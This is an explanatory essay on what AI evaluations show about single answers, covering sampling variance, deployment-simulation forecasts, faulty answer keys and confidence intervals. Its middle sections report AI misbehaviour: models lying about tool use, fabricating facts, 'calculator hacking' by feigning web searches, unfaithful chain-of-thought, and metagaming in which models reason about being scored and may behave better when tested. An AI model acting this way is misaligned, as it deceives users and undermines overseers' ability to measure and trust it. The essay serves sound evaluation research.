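# What pre-deployment evaluation can and cannot show about a single AI answer

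## What an evaluation measures and what one answer leaves open

An evaluation of an AI model is a test in which people give the model chosen inputs and score its outputs. Developers, government institutes and outside firms run these tests before a model's release. Each question or task is called an item. A grader, which can be a person, a program or a second AI model, marks each output right or wrong. The evaluators then usually combine the marks into a single aggregate score, such as the percentage right.

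After release, a user gets one answer, usually to a question that no evaluator asked. In an invented example, a company builds an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Before release, evaluators ask it 500 questions, once each, and a grader compares the answers with a key that pharmacists wrote. The assistant gets 480 right (96%), and the company publishes the test report. A user then asks whether two particular drugs are safe to take together, which was not among the 500 questions. The assistant replies that they are, says it is 95% sure, and gives three reasons: different liver enzymes break the two drugs down, neither drug slows the kidneys, and doctors often prescribe the pair.

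The 95% and the 96% are similar only by coincidence. Evaluators got the 96% by counting, whereas the assistant wrote the 95% as part of its answer.

### Two draws

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software that runs the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose the assistant has written "there is" and the token "no" has a probability of 0.9, while "a" has 0.1. Nine users in ten will read that there is no known interaction between the drugs, while the tenth will read that there is one. The rest of the tenth user's answer will build on that claim.

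A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, reports that outputs still vary at this setting, for example because of the way providers process requests in batches. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated questions word for word without deliberate randomness and found that two answers differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

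A model's success probability on a question is how often it would answer correctly if asked that question many times under the same settings. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) treats performance on a single query this way. This probability can differ a lot between questions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a system that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another.

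So a test draws twice. The evaluators draw questions from some larger population of questions, and then they draw an output from the model for each one. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, turn this picture into a small statistical model. Question number *i* arrives with its own success probability *pᵢ*, which comes from an unknown distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Every answer to that question is then the toss of a coin that lands on "right" with probability *pᵢ*. With *n* questions and *k* answers to each, the variance of the score, meaning how much it would move about if someone repeated the whole exercise with fresh questions, is

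Var(score) = (μ − μ² − σ²) / (nk) + σ² / n

The term containing *k* comes from sampling outputs, and evaluators can shrink it by asking each question more times. The term σ²/*n* comes from sampling questions, and they can shrink it only by adding more questions.

The evaluators asked the medicines assistant each question once, so *k* = 1, and the two σ² terms cancel to leave μ(1 − μ)/*n*. Under this model, each mark is "right" with probability μ regardless of the spread of the success probabilities, so the 500 marks by themselves contain no information about that spread.

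Very different populations of questions could produce a score near 480, and they imply different chances of success on the drug question. The assistant might have a 96% chance on every question, including the drug question. It might always get 96% of questions right and always get the other 4% wrong, in which case its chance on the drug question is either 100% or 0%. Or it might always succeed on 90% of questions and have a 60% chance on each of the rest, which also averages 96%, and its chance on the drug question is then either 100% or 60%. A second run of the same test would help to tell these populations apart. If every question had a 96% chance, the assistant would again fail about 20 questions, but only about one of them would be a question it failed before. If the failures were fixed, it would fail the same questions again.

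Real tests contain mixtures of this kind. Zhang and colleagues asked four open-weight models from 2024 every question in four benchmarks 50 times. On three of the benchmarks, the success probabilities for individual questions ranged from 0 to 1, with many in the middle. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, more of them were near 0 or 1. The largest model was also the most consistent, so today's much stronger models may well have fewer questions with probabilities in the middle, though that is a guess from four models.

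Two tests can have the same average score but differ in ways the average doesn't show. *New Report*, a summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two sets of puzzles, with a group of models averaging roughly 83% on each. One set was about small tables of data, and the other was about whether logical arguments were valid. Results on any given question were fairly consistent for the tables and less so for the arguments, while differences between questions were larger for the tables.

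How much of a score's uncertainty comes from drawing questions and how much from drawing outputs depends on what the evaluators use the score for. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of 1,000 language-teaching tasks with three runs of each, differences between tasks made up 85% to 92% of the variance behind a model's overall score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds across many tests that when two models are compared on the same questions, noise from drawing outputs typically exceeds noise from drawing questions. A hard question tends to be hard for both models, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation between questions. For a reader who has only one model's score, *L2-Bench* is the closer comparison.

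### Four quantities

With the two draws in view, it is possible to separate four things that people easily run together when they read "96% accurate".

| Quantity | What kind of thing it is | In the medicines case |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the items | An average over the questions in the test | 96%, from one run |
| Expected score on similar questions | An average over a population of questions | Unknown; the 96% is an estimate of it |
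| Success probability of one question | A probability for that question | Unknown; nobody tested the drug question |
| Whether this output is right | A fact | Unknown to the user |

Another run on the same items could give a slightly different score, perhaps 478 or 483. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the publication behind the NIST summary, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of items, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to them. Which one a reader needs depends on the use. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. If those are the only questions that will ever come up, only performance on them matters. Generalised accuracy is more relevant to the user with the two drugs, whose question may not be among the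 test items.

"Similar questions" is a loose phrase. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions as a draw from an unseen "super-population", and much later work has adopted the idea. This population is a useful fiction, since nobody has a list of all the questions that people might ask about medicines. Zhang and colleagues concede that their own assumption of independent draws may fail, because test questions often share a subject or a source. Users' questions may also come from an entirely different population. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, notes that a model receives a far wider range of requests after release than evaluators can try beforehand, and treats how far results generalise as a separate problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that results on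 pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

Even if the drug question had been in the test, one recorded answer would be weak evidence of how likely the model is to answer it correctly. Faghih and colleagues compared the single mark that a benchmark records for a question with the same model's results on several rewordings of it. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the median model's mark differed from its result on most of the rewordings for 11.3% of questions. A user also cannot work out the probability from how easy the question looks. NIST found only a weak relation between the difficulty labels that writers of a graduate-level science test gave their questions and the questions' actual difficulty for 22 leading models.

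Whether this particular output is right depends on whether the two drugs are safe together, not on how often the model answers the question correctly. A user can get a wrong answer to a question with a success probability of 0.99, or a right answer to one with a success probability of 0.3.

A correct answer can also be marked wrong, or a wrong one correct, because the grader's rule or answer key can be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K are mislabelled or ambiguous. If the pharmacists' key were equally faulty, it would have problems on about 25 of the 500 questions, more than the 20 the assistant failed. The 96% could then be too low or too high,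 and a reader couldn't tell which from the total alone.

### The reasons that come with the answer

The user can also look at the model's three reasons. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The reasons a user sees may be part of that text, a summary of it, or an explanation the model adds afterwards. Whether these reasons are extra evidence depends on two separate properties.

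Stated reasons support an answer if, when true, they make it true or likely. A grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a right answer with irrelevant reasons, so a high score does not show that the reasons support the answer.

In the medicines case, it may be true that different enzymes break down the two drugs and that neither drug slows the kidneys, but these reasons don't rule out the main danger. If both drugs thin the blood, taking them together could still cause dangerous bleeding. An explanation can also rest on a false reason that would settle the question if it were true. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, compares two answers to the same question from models of different sizes. Both explanations are fluent, confident and about the same length, but they disagree on one anatomical fact, and the model that gets it wrong reasons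 coherently from that error to the wrong answer. Evaluators can check for support, but they have to do so deliberately. For systems that look up sources, Anthropic recommends a separate grader to verify that the sources support each claim.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons describe what caused its answer. A high evaluation score does not show that those reasons are faithful, because a model can reach correct answers through a process that its stated reasons leave out.

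*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a triangle whose longest side is 13 cm. A model may write in its working that the side is 16 cm, then use 13 a few lines later and get the perimeter right without mentioning the correction. Following the written steps would give a different result, so the 13 must have come from something other than those steps. A grader with an answer key would mark the item correct, but someone reading the working line by line could catch the inconsistency between 16 and 13. If the written steps are consistent but leave out what drove the answer, detecting the omission takes other methods, such as altering the prompt or looking inside the model.

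A judgement about the two drugs based on the published 96% should start with how the evaluators chose their 500 questions. The next topics are what the average implies for similar questions, what a test of this size can rule out about rare failures, and the difficulty of applying a group's success rate to a single answer. Asking the assistant again, in the same or different words, may add information. Its stated 95% may too, if its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The three reasons come last, with their support considered before their faithfulness.

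## How evaluations and audits choose what to test

The published 96% depends on which 500 questions the evaluators asked, how many answers they drew for each, what settings they ran the assistant under, and who marked the answers. It makes sense to check a test report in that order, because if the questions are nothing like the ones users ask, more answers per question and better marking will only give a more precise score on the wrong kind of question. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, lists the evaluators' tasks in a similar order: choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, then analyse and report the results.

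### Three ways to choose inputs

The pharmacists who wrote the answer key may also have written the questions. Questions written this way have known answers, and the pharmacists can make sure that every class of drug appears. The score then estimates how well the assistant does on questions that the pharmacists thought of and could write a key for.

Even a careful test depends on which answers are easy to check and which experts the organisers know. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. They kept problems that AI systems could already solve, because they wanted the set to represent the field. But every problem needed an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not in print. The organisers invited experts they knew, and some fields, such as quantum field theory, supply more hard calculations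 with checkable answers than others. The best system scored 98% on these well-defined calculations, but Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists also have to decide which calculations are worth doing.

The mix of topics also matters. Suppose 50 of the 500 medicine questions are about drug interactions and the assistant fails eight of them, while the other 12 failures are among the remaining 450. It then gets 84% of the interaction questions right and 97.3% of the rest. If 40% of users' questions are about interactions, it will be right 0.4 × 84% + 0.6 × 97.3% = 92% of the time. A reader can make this correction only if the report gives results by topic and somebody knows how often users ask about each topic.

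Evaluators can also pick inputs that provoke failures. OpenAI keeps a set called Challenging Prompts, made up of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) searches for easy questions that leading models fail. Because such sets produce many failures from few questions, evaluators can use them to see where a model fails and whether a fix has worked.

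The failure rate on a set like this is a poor guide to ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives both rates for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The model produced harassing content on 21% of the challenging prompts for that category, but in only 63 of every 100,000 turns in real use (a turn is one reply by the model), a ratio of about 330. For sexual content, the figures were 6.7% and 110 per 100,000, a ratio of about 60, so no single conversion factor would work. For extremism, the rate on the challenging prompts was zero, yet the model produced such content 4.6 times per 100,000 turns in real use. The set is probably also biased towards old failures. A prompt is included because an earlier model failed on it, so a new model with new weaknesses can look better than it is.

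The remaining design replays real conversations. Evaluators cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. They don't have to guess what users ask, and the failure rate in the sample estimates the failure rate in use, as long as users keep asking similar things. However, real messages don't come with an answer key, so a grader has to judge each reply from scratch. Judging whether a model falsely claimed to have run a search is easier than judging whether two drugs are safe together.

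### Deployment simulation

OpenAI's study of replay, published in June 2026, is useful mainly because the researchers compared their forecasts with what happened after release. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the model already in use. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
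2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated search over these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the AI grader that counts each kind, and take the rate among the replayed replies as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast rates were.

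Each replay covers a single reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It excluded business accounts, the coding product Codex, access through the developer interface, and any conversation with an attached file. The reported rates therefore would not cover a medicines assistant that a company built on the developer interface.

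For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast rates for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as help with violent crime or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The table gives five of the 20, chosen to include good and bad forecasts. All rates are incidents per 100,000 turns.

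| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### How good the forecasts were

For a decision about release, the direction of change may matter more than the exact rate. Across three releases and nine categories of disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the challenging prompts for 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because the extremism prompts gave a failure rate of zero for every model and so couldn't predict a direction. Over all 27 changes, replay's lead was smaller, with 20 correct predictions to the challenging prompts'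 16.

The researchers also compared the size of the forecast and real rates. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. A logarithmic scale suits rates that run from about 1 to over 300 per 100,000, because it treats a doubling from 2 the same as a doubling from 200. But that wide range also raises the correlation, because any forecast that puts common misbehaviours above rare ones will correlate fairly well. Individual forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

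A harder rival is the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Before looking at the outcomes, the researchers registered the claim that replay would beat this assumption. If a forecast gives a misbehaviour probability *p* and it occurs *K* times in *N* turns, the forecast's penalty is

−(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) / *N*

A forecast gets a low penalty if it made the observed count likely. Replay had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher, and the statistical test did not support the claim (p = 0.66). Three categories had the largest effect on the average. Replay's forecasts were much better for lying about tools and much worse for fabricated facts, and these two differences almost cancel. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

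Reusing the old rate is a good forecast when little changes, and many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's. Replay came closer to the real rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before release which group a category will be in.

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then improved the replay environment and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of the researchers looked at the outcomes. Later the team corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, so the final comparison was no longer blind. Both corrections made replay look worse, which is some reassurance that they were made honestly.

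The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Using GPT-5.2's old rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three. Replay was better for discovering this behaviour than for estimating its rate. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running their automated search on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment. This is one example of a fairly common failure, and finding failures too rare to appear in the sample requires other methods.

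### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can go wrong because users' conversations have changed since the sample was taken, or because the replay environment differs from the real product. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release.

Let *F* be the original forecast, from GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations. Let *S* be the rate when GPT-5.4 is replayed on its own conversations, and *R* the real rate. Then

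*F*/*R* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*R*)

Apart from sampling noise, *F*/*S* differs from 1 only because the conversations changed, and *S*/*R* differs from 1 only because the environment was unfaithful. The two errors can partly cancel. If *F* is 20, *S* is 10 and *R* is 40, the change in conversations doubles the forecast and the unfaithful environment divides it by four, so the forecast is half the real rate.

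For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They say they have since fixed this, but the fix has yet to be confirmed on a later release.

Tool use is harder to test. A model that edits files or sends network requests depends on files and systems that have changed since the original conversation, and evaluators can't let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second AI model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time.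 This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had aids such as the original conversation and a copy of the code.

Changes in conversations also matter, since rates often drifted while the model stayed the same. For the median category, rates varied more during one model's time in use than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions during those periods, so users may not have caused all of the drift. Either way, a measured rate describes the particular weeks sampled, and the researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

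### Replay with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and used the failure rates in those replies to forecast the rates in real use. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and their correlation with the actual rates was 0.65.

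WildChat is dated, and it never closely resembled current use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Errors were much larger for six categories related to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks. In the main study, Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside evaluator can use public chats to learn roughly which failures are common, but probably not to choose between two similar models.

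The company with the medicines assistant might have to make do with something similar. If this is its first product, it has no earlier conversations to replay, so it would have to take questions from a pharmacy helpline, for example, or from a trial with a few hundred users.

### Models that recognise a test

Replayed conversations also look less like tests. A model shows evaluation awareness when it classifies a conversation as a test, rightly or wrongly. If a model behaves better when it correctly classifies a conversation as a test, the test will understate how often it misbehaves in use.

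Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, meaning good conduct. They also searched for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the output. The written tests cover conduct (whether a model schemes or cheats) and capability (such as mathematics and programming).

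| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conduct tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The first row shows how recognisable the tests are, not whether the model thought about being tested while answering. The separate copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style wording or a request to create a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school work.

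The other two rows bear more directly on the worry about distorted results. On a scale from 0 to 100, an AI monitor rated metagaming's average influence on the model's decisions at 50 in the scheming tests and 73 in the cheating tests, compared with 0.08 in real use. These scores are one model's readings of another's written reasoning, so they would miss any recognition that the second model didn't write down. Still, gaps this large make it hard to use a misbehaviour rate from a written conduct test to predict how the model will behave with ordinary users.

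The worry is probably smaller for a test of knowledge. On a school mathematics competition, the separate copy recognised almost every transcript as a test, but only about 1.5% of the model's reasoning included metagaming. The 500 medicine questions would be just as easy to recognise, but the assistant would still have to know the answers. It might, however, check its work more carefully than it would for a user.

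### Which system produced the outputs

Evaluators also choose how many outputs to draw per input. OpenAI's replay drew one reply for each sampled message, and the medicines test drew one per question, which is enough to estimate an overall rate. If evaluators draw several outputs, readers need to know how they combined them to interpret the result. Suppose the assistant has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and the evaluators count the question as passed if any of four independent attempts is right. The assistant will pass about 97% of the time, but a user who asks once still has only a 60% chance of getting a correct answer.

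Evaluators also choose the settings, which include the version of the model, the developer's standing instructions, the tools available and any filters around the model. Web access raised the best system's score in *TheoPhysEval* from 92% to 98%, or from 46 problems to 49. The effect was small across systems, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that models have memorised much of the physics literature. Tools could matter far more for questions about facts that change, such as a new safety warning about a drug.

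A test of chatbots before the US midterm elections in November 2026 led to a dispute over settings. Researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good entered popular Google autocomplete searches, word for word, into seven AI products. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

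Part of the test accessed Claude through Anthropic's interface for programmers. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a story for the US broadcaster NPR. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. If so, the interface explains little of the one-in-three figure. The objection was still reasonable, because voters use the whole product, and a test of the model without its usual safeguards doesn't measure that product.

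Different inputs on the same subject also gave very different figures. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. Neither 13.9% nor 48% is a general error rate for chatbots on elections. A guide contains more facts than an answer about a registration deadline, so it has more chances to go wrong.

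Test results can also go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 newer models and classed 44% of them as expired, meaning no more than about a fifth of the original effect remained. Most of the expired findings were failures that newer models no longer make, such as inventing references. An old report on the medicines assistant may therefore overstate the current version's failures, but a reader shouldn't count on that, because three of the 50 effects had grown stronger.

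### Who marked the answers, and against what

The election test also shows how much the marking rule can change the reported result. Of the voting-logistics answers, 13.9% contained something wrong or outdated, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

An evaluation also needs a rule for scoring refusals. When the researchers asked the voting questions in Spanish, 32% of responses were refusals, errors or no answer, compared with 14% in English. Suppose that 15 of the 20 failures in the medicines test were replies such as "ask your pharmacist". The assistant would then have been right in 480 of the 485 cases where it gave a definite answer, or 99%. A user who has received a definite answer would want this figure, which leaves out the refusals.

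Some test items are themselves faulty. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, sorts these into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a program that rejects "4.00" because the key has "4". MMLU, a general knowledge test, has been used and scrutinized for years, yet *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of its questions contain errors, and researchers are still finding more.

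Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for wrong answer keys by comparing the answers of 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their preprint of 1 December 2026 covers 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

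When a dozen strong models unanimously contradict an answer key, the key is usually wrong. But this signal misses many wrong keys. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys among the same questions, and the models had unanimously contradicted only 34 of them. It also can't catch a wrong key that the models agree with. If a textbook error appears in both the pharmacists' key and the assistant's training data, the assistant is marked correct for repeating it.

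Medical tests have similar faults. In *From Small to Large*, 12 models all missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the keys and judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. It also found fault with another 60 among 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 left the ranking of the 12 models unchanged. That is reassuring for choosing between models, but not for estimating how often one model is wrong, because a faulty key on a question that every model misses lowers all their scores equally. The model that checked the keys may also make some of the same mistakes as the models tested.

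In *TheoPhysEval*, graders at first marked several correct answers wrong because the experts' own solutions contained errors. After the final runs, the organisers also found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and widened the key to accept the conventions they had seen in the answers. These corrections look justified. But people tend to recheck the answers that disagree with the key, and rechecking only those can raise a score but never lower it. If the pharmacists rechecked only the assistant's 20 failures, its score could stay at 96% or rise. To find answers wrongly marked correct, they would also have to recheck a sample of the 480 answers that passed.

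When a behaviour is rare, even a low rate of false alarms from an AI grader can distort the count. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 turns and the grader catches all 10, but also wrongly flags one harmless turn in 10,000. It will report about 20 incidents, twice the true number. OpenAI used the same graders before and after release, so its forecast could still look perfect if the graders doubled both counts. The study shows agreement between two sets of grader counts, but separate checks of the graders are needed to tell how close either set is to the truth.

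### Audits of the developer

An audit can examine a developer's procedures instead of a model's outputs. It can check, for example, whether the company ran the tests it promised or acted on the results. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. People with this access may be able to find out whether a company left out an embarrassing test or changed the settings between test and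 release, which a reader of the published report can't see. Their findings can affect how far to trust the 96%, but they don't supply another accuracy figure, and a company with excellent procedures can still release a model that is wrong about two drugs.

### What a perfect replay would give

If OpenAI's replay had matched the real product exactly, users' conversations had stayed the same, and the graders had made no mistakes, the forecast for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4 from a large enough sample would have matched the real rate of 322 per 100,000 turns. A user would then know that about one reply in 310 contains a fabrication of this kind, but could not tell from the rate whether the reply on the screen contains one.

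The category is also narrower than its name suggests, covering only cases in which the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it isn't. If the medicines assistant is wrong about the two drugs but its reasoning shows no sign of doubt or deception, the error falls outside that category and probably outside the other 19. To count such errors, evaluators would have to add a category for wrong answers about drug interactions and get pharmacists to mark the replies. They could then publish how often the assistant is wrong about interactions in real use. That rate would be more useful to this user than the 96% figure, but the pharmacists would not have marked this user's answer.

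## What an average score supports

The 96% score on the medicines test is an estimate, even if the test's 500 questions resemble the ones users ask, its settings match the released product, and the pharmacists' answer key is right. Another 500 equally suitable questions would probably have produced a slightly different score.

The standard error measures how far such scores typically fall from the average over all similar questions. For a score *s* on *n* questions, each marked right or wrong, it is

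√(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*) = √(0.96 × 0.04 / 500) ≈ 0.0088

or 0.88 percentage points. Because *n* is under a square root, evaluators need four times as many questions to halve it.

### The interval around 96%

The 95% interval that is quickest to calculate extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from 94.3% to 97.7%. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few questions or few failures. If a model gets 20 questions out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 100%, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail.

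Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they had set themselves. With 100 questions, only 92.5% of the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from *p* instead of from the score. Solving for *p* gives the limits

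[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 480 correct answers out of 500, the interval runs from 93.9% to 97.4%. It extends further below 96% than above it because a score cannot exceed 100%. With 500 questions, the limits given by the two methods differ by less than half a percentage point.

The interval estimates the assistant's average accuracy over similar questions. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain that average. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often misread this as a 95% probability that the average lies in their one interval. A Bayesian interval does have that meaning, but it requires an assumption about how plausible each accuracy was before the test. If we assume every accuracy was equally plausible, the Bayesian limits here are almost identical to Wilson's.

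Both intervals are ranges for the assistant's average score, not for its answer about the two drugs. If the assistant had answered 48,000 of 50,000 questions correctly, the interval would shrink to 95.8–96.2%. The user would then know the average precisely, but not whether this answer was among the 4% that are wrong.

### Questions that come in groups

These calculations treat the questions as independent draws. But the pharmacists may have written five questions about each of 100 drugs, and an assistant with wrong information about a drug will probably fail several of the five questions on it. The 500 marks would then contain less information than 500 independent ones.

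If every group has *m* questions, and the marks within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Dividing 500 by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent questions, which the table uses to recalculate the interval.

| Failures within a drug's five questions | Worth in independent questions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
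| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 500 | 0.88 points | 93.9% to 97.4% |
| Somewhat related (ρ = 0.25) | 250 | 1.24 points | 92.8% to 97.8% |
| All five fail or none do (ρ = 1) | 100 | 1.96 points | 90.2% to 98.4% |

Grouping can make the standard error much larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives standard errors for Anthropic models with and without a correction for grouping. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On a third test, RACE-H, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%. A reader can't work out the size of the correction from the score, so a test report should give the number of groups as well as the number of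 questions.

Repeated answers to one question also form a group. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question, and their basic formula for the standard error treats every answer as independent. Suppose the medicines assistant had answered each question ten times and again scored 96%. That formula would give a standard error of 0.28 points. But if the assistant failed the same 20 questions every time, the other nine runs would have added no information, and the standard error should still be 0.88 points. The paper's later formula correctly separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. It also shows that, for a fixed number of answers, evaluators estimate the average better by adding new questions than by repeating old ones.

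Results vary with prompt wording, temperature and the scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) warns that adding more questions does not by itself remove this variation.

### Two accuracies and their intervals

So far the interval has been for generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy needs a different one. With *pᵢ* as the success probability of question *i*, the definitions of Keller and colleagues become

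Benchmark accuracy = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*) / *n*

Generalised accuracy = the expected value of *pᵢ* when question *i* is a random draw from the population

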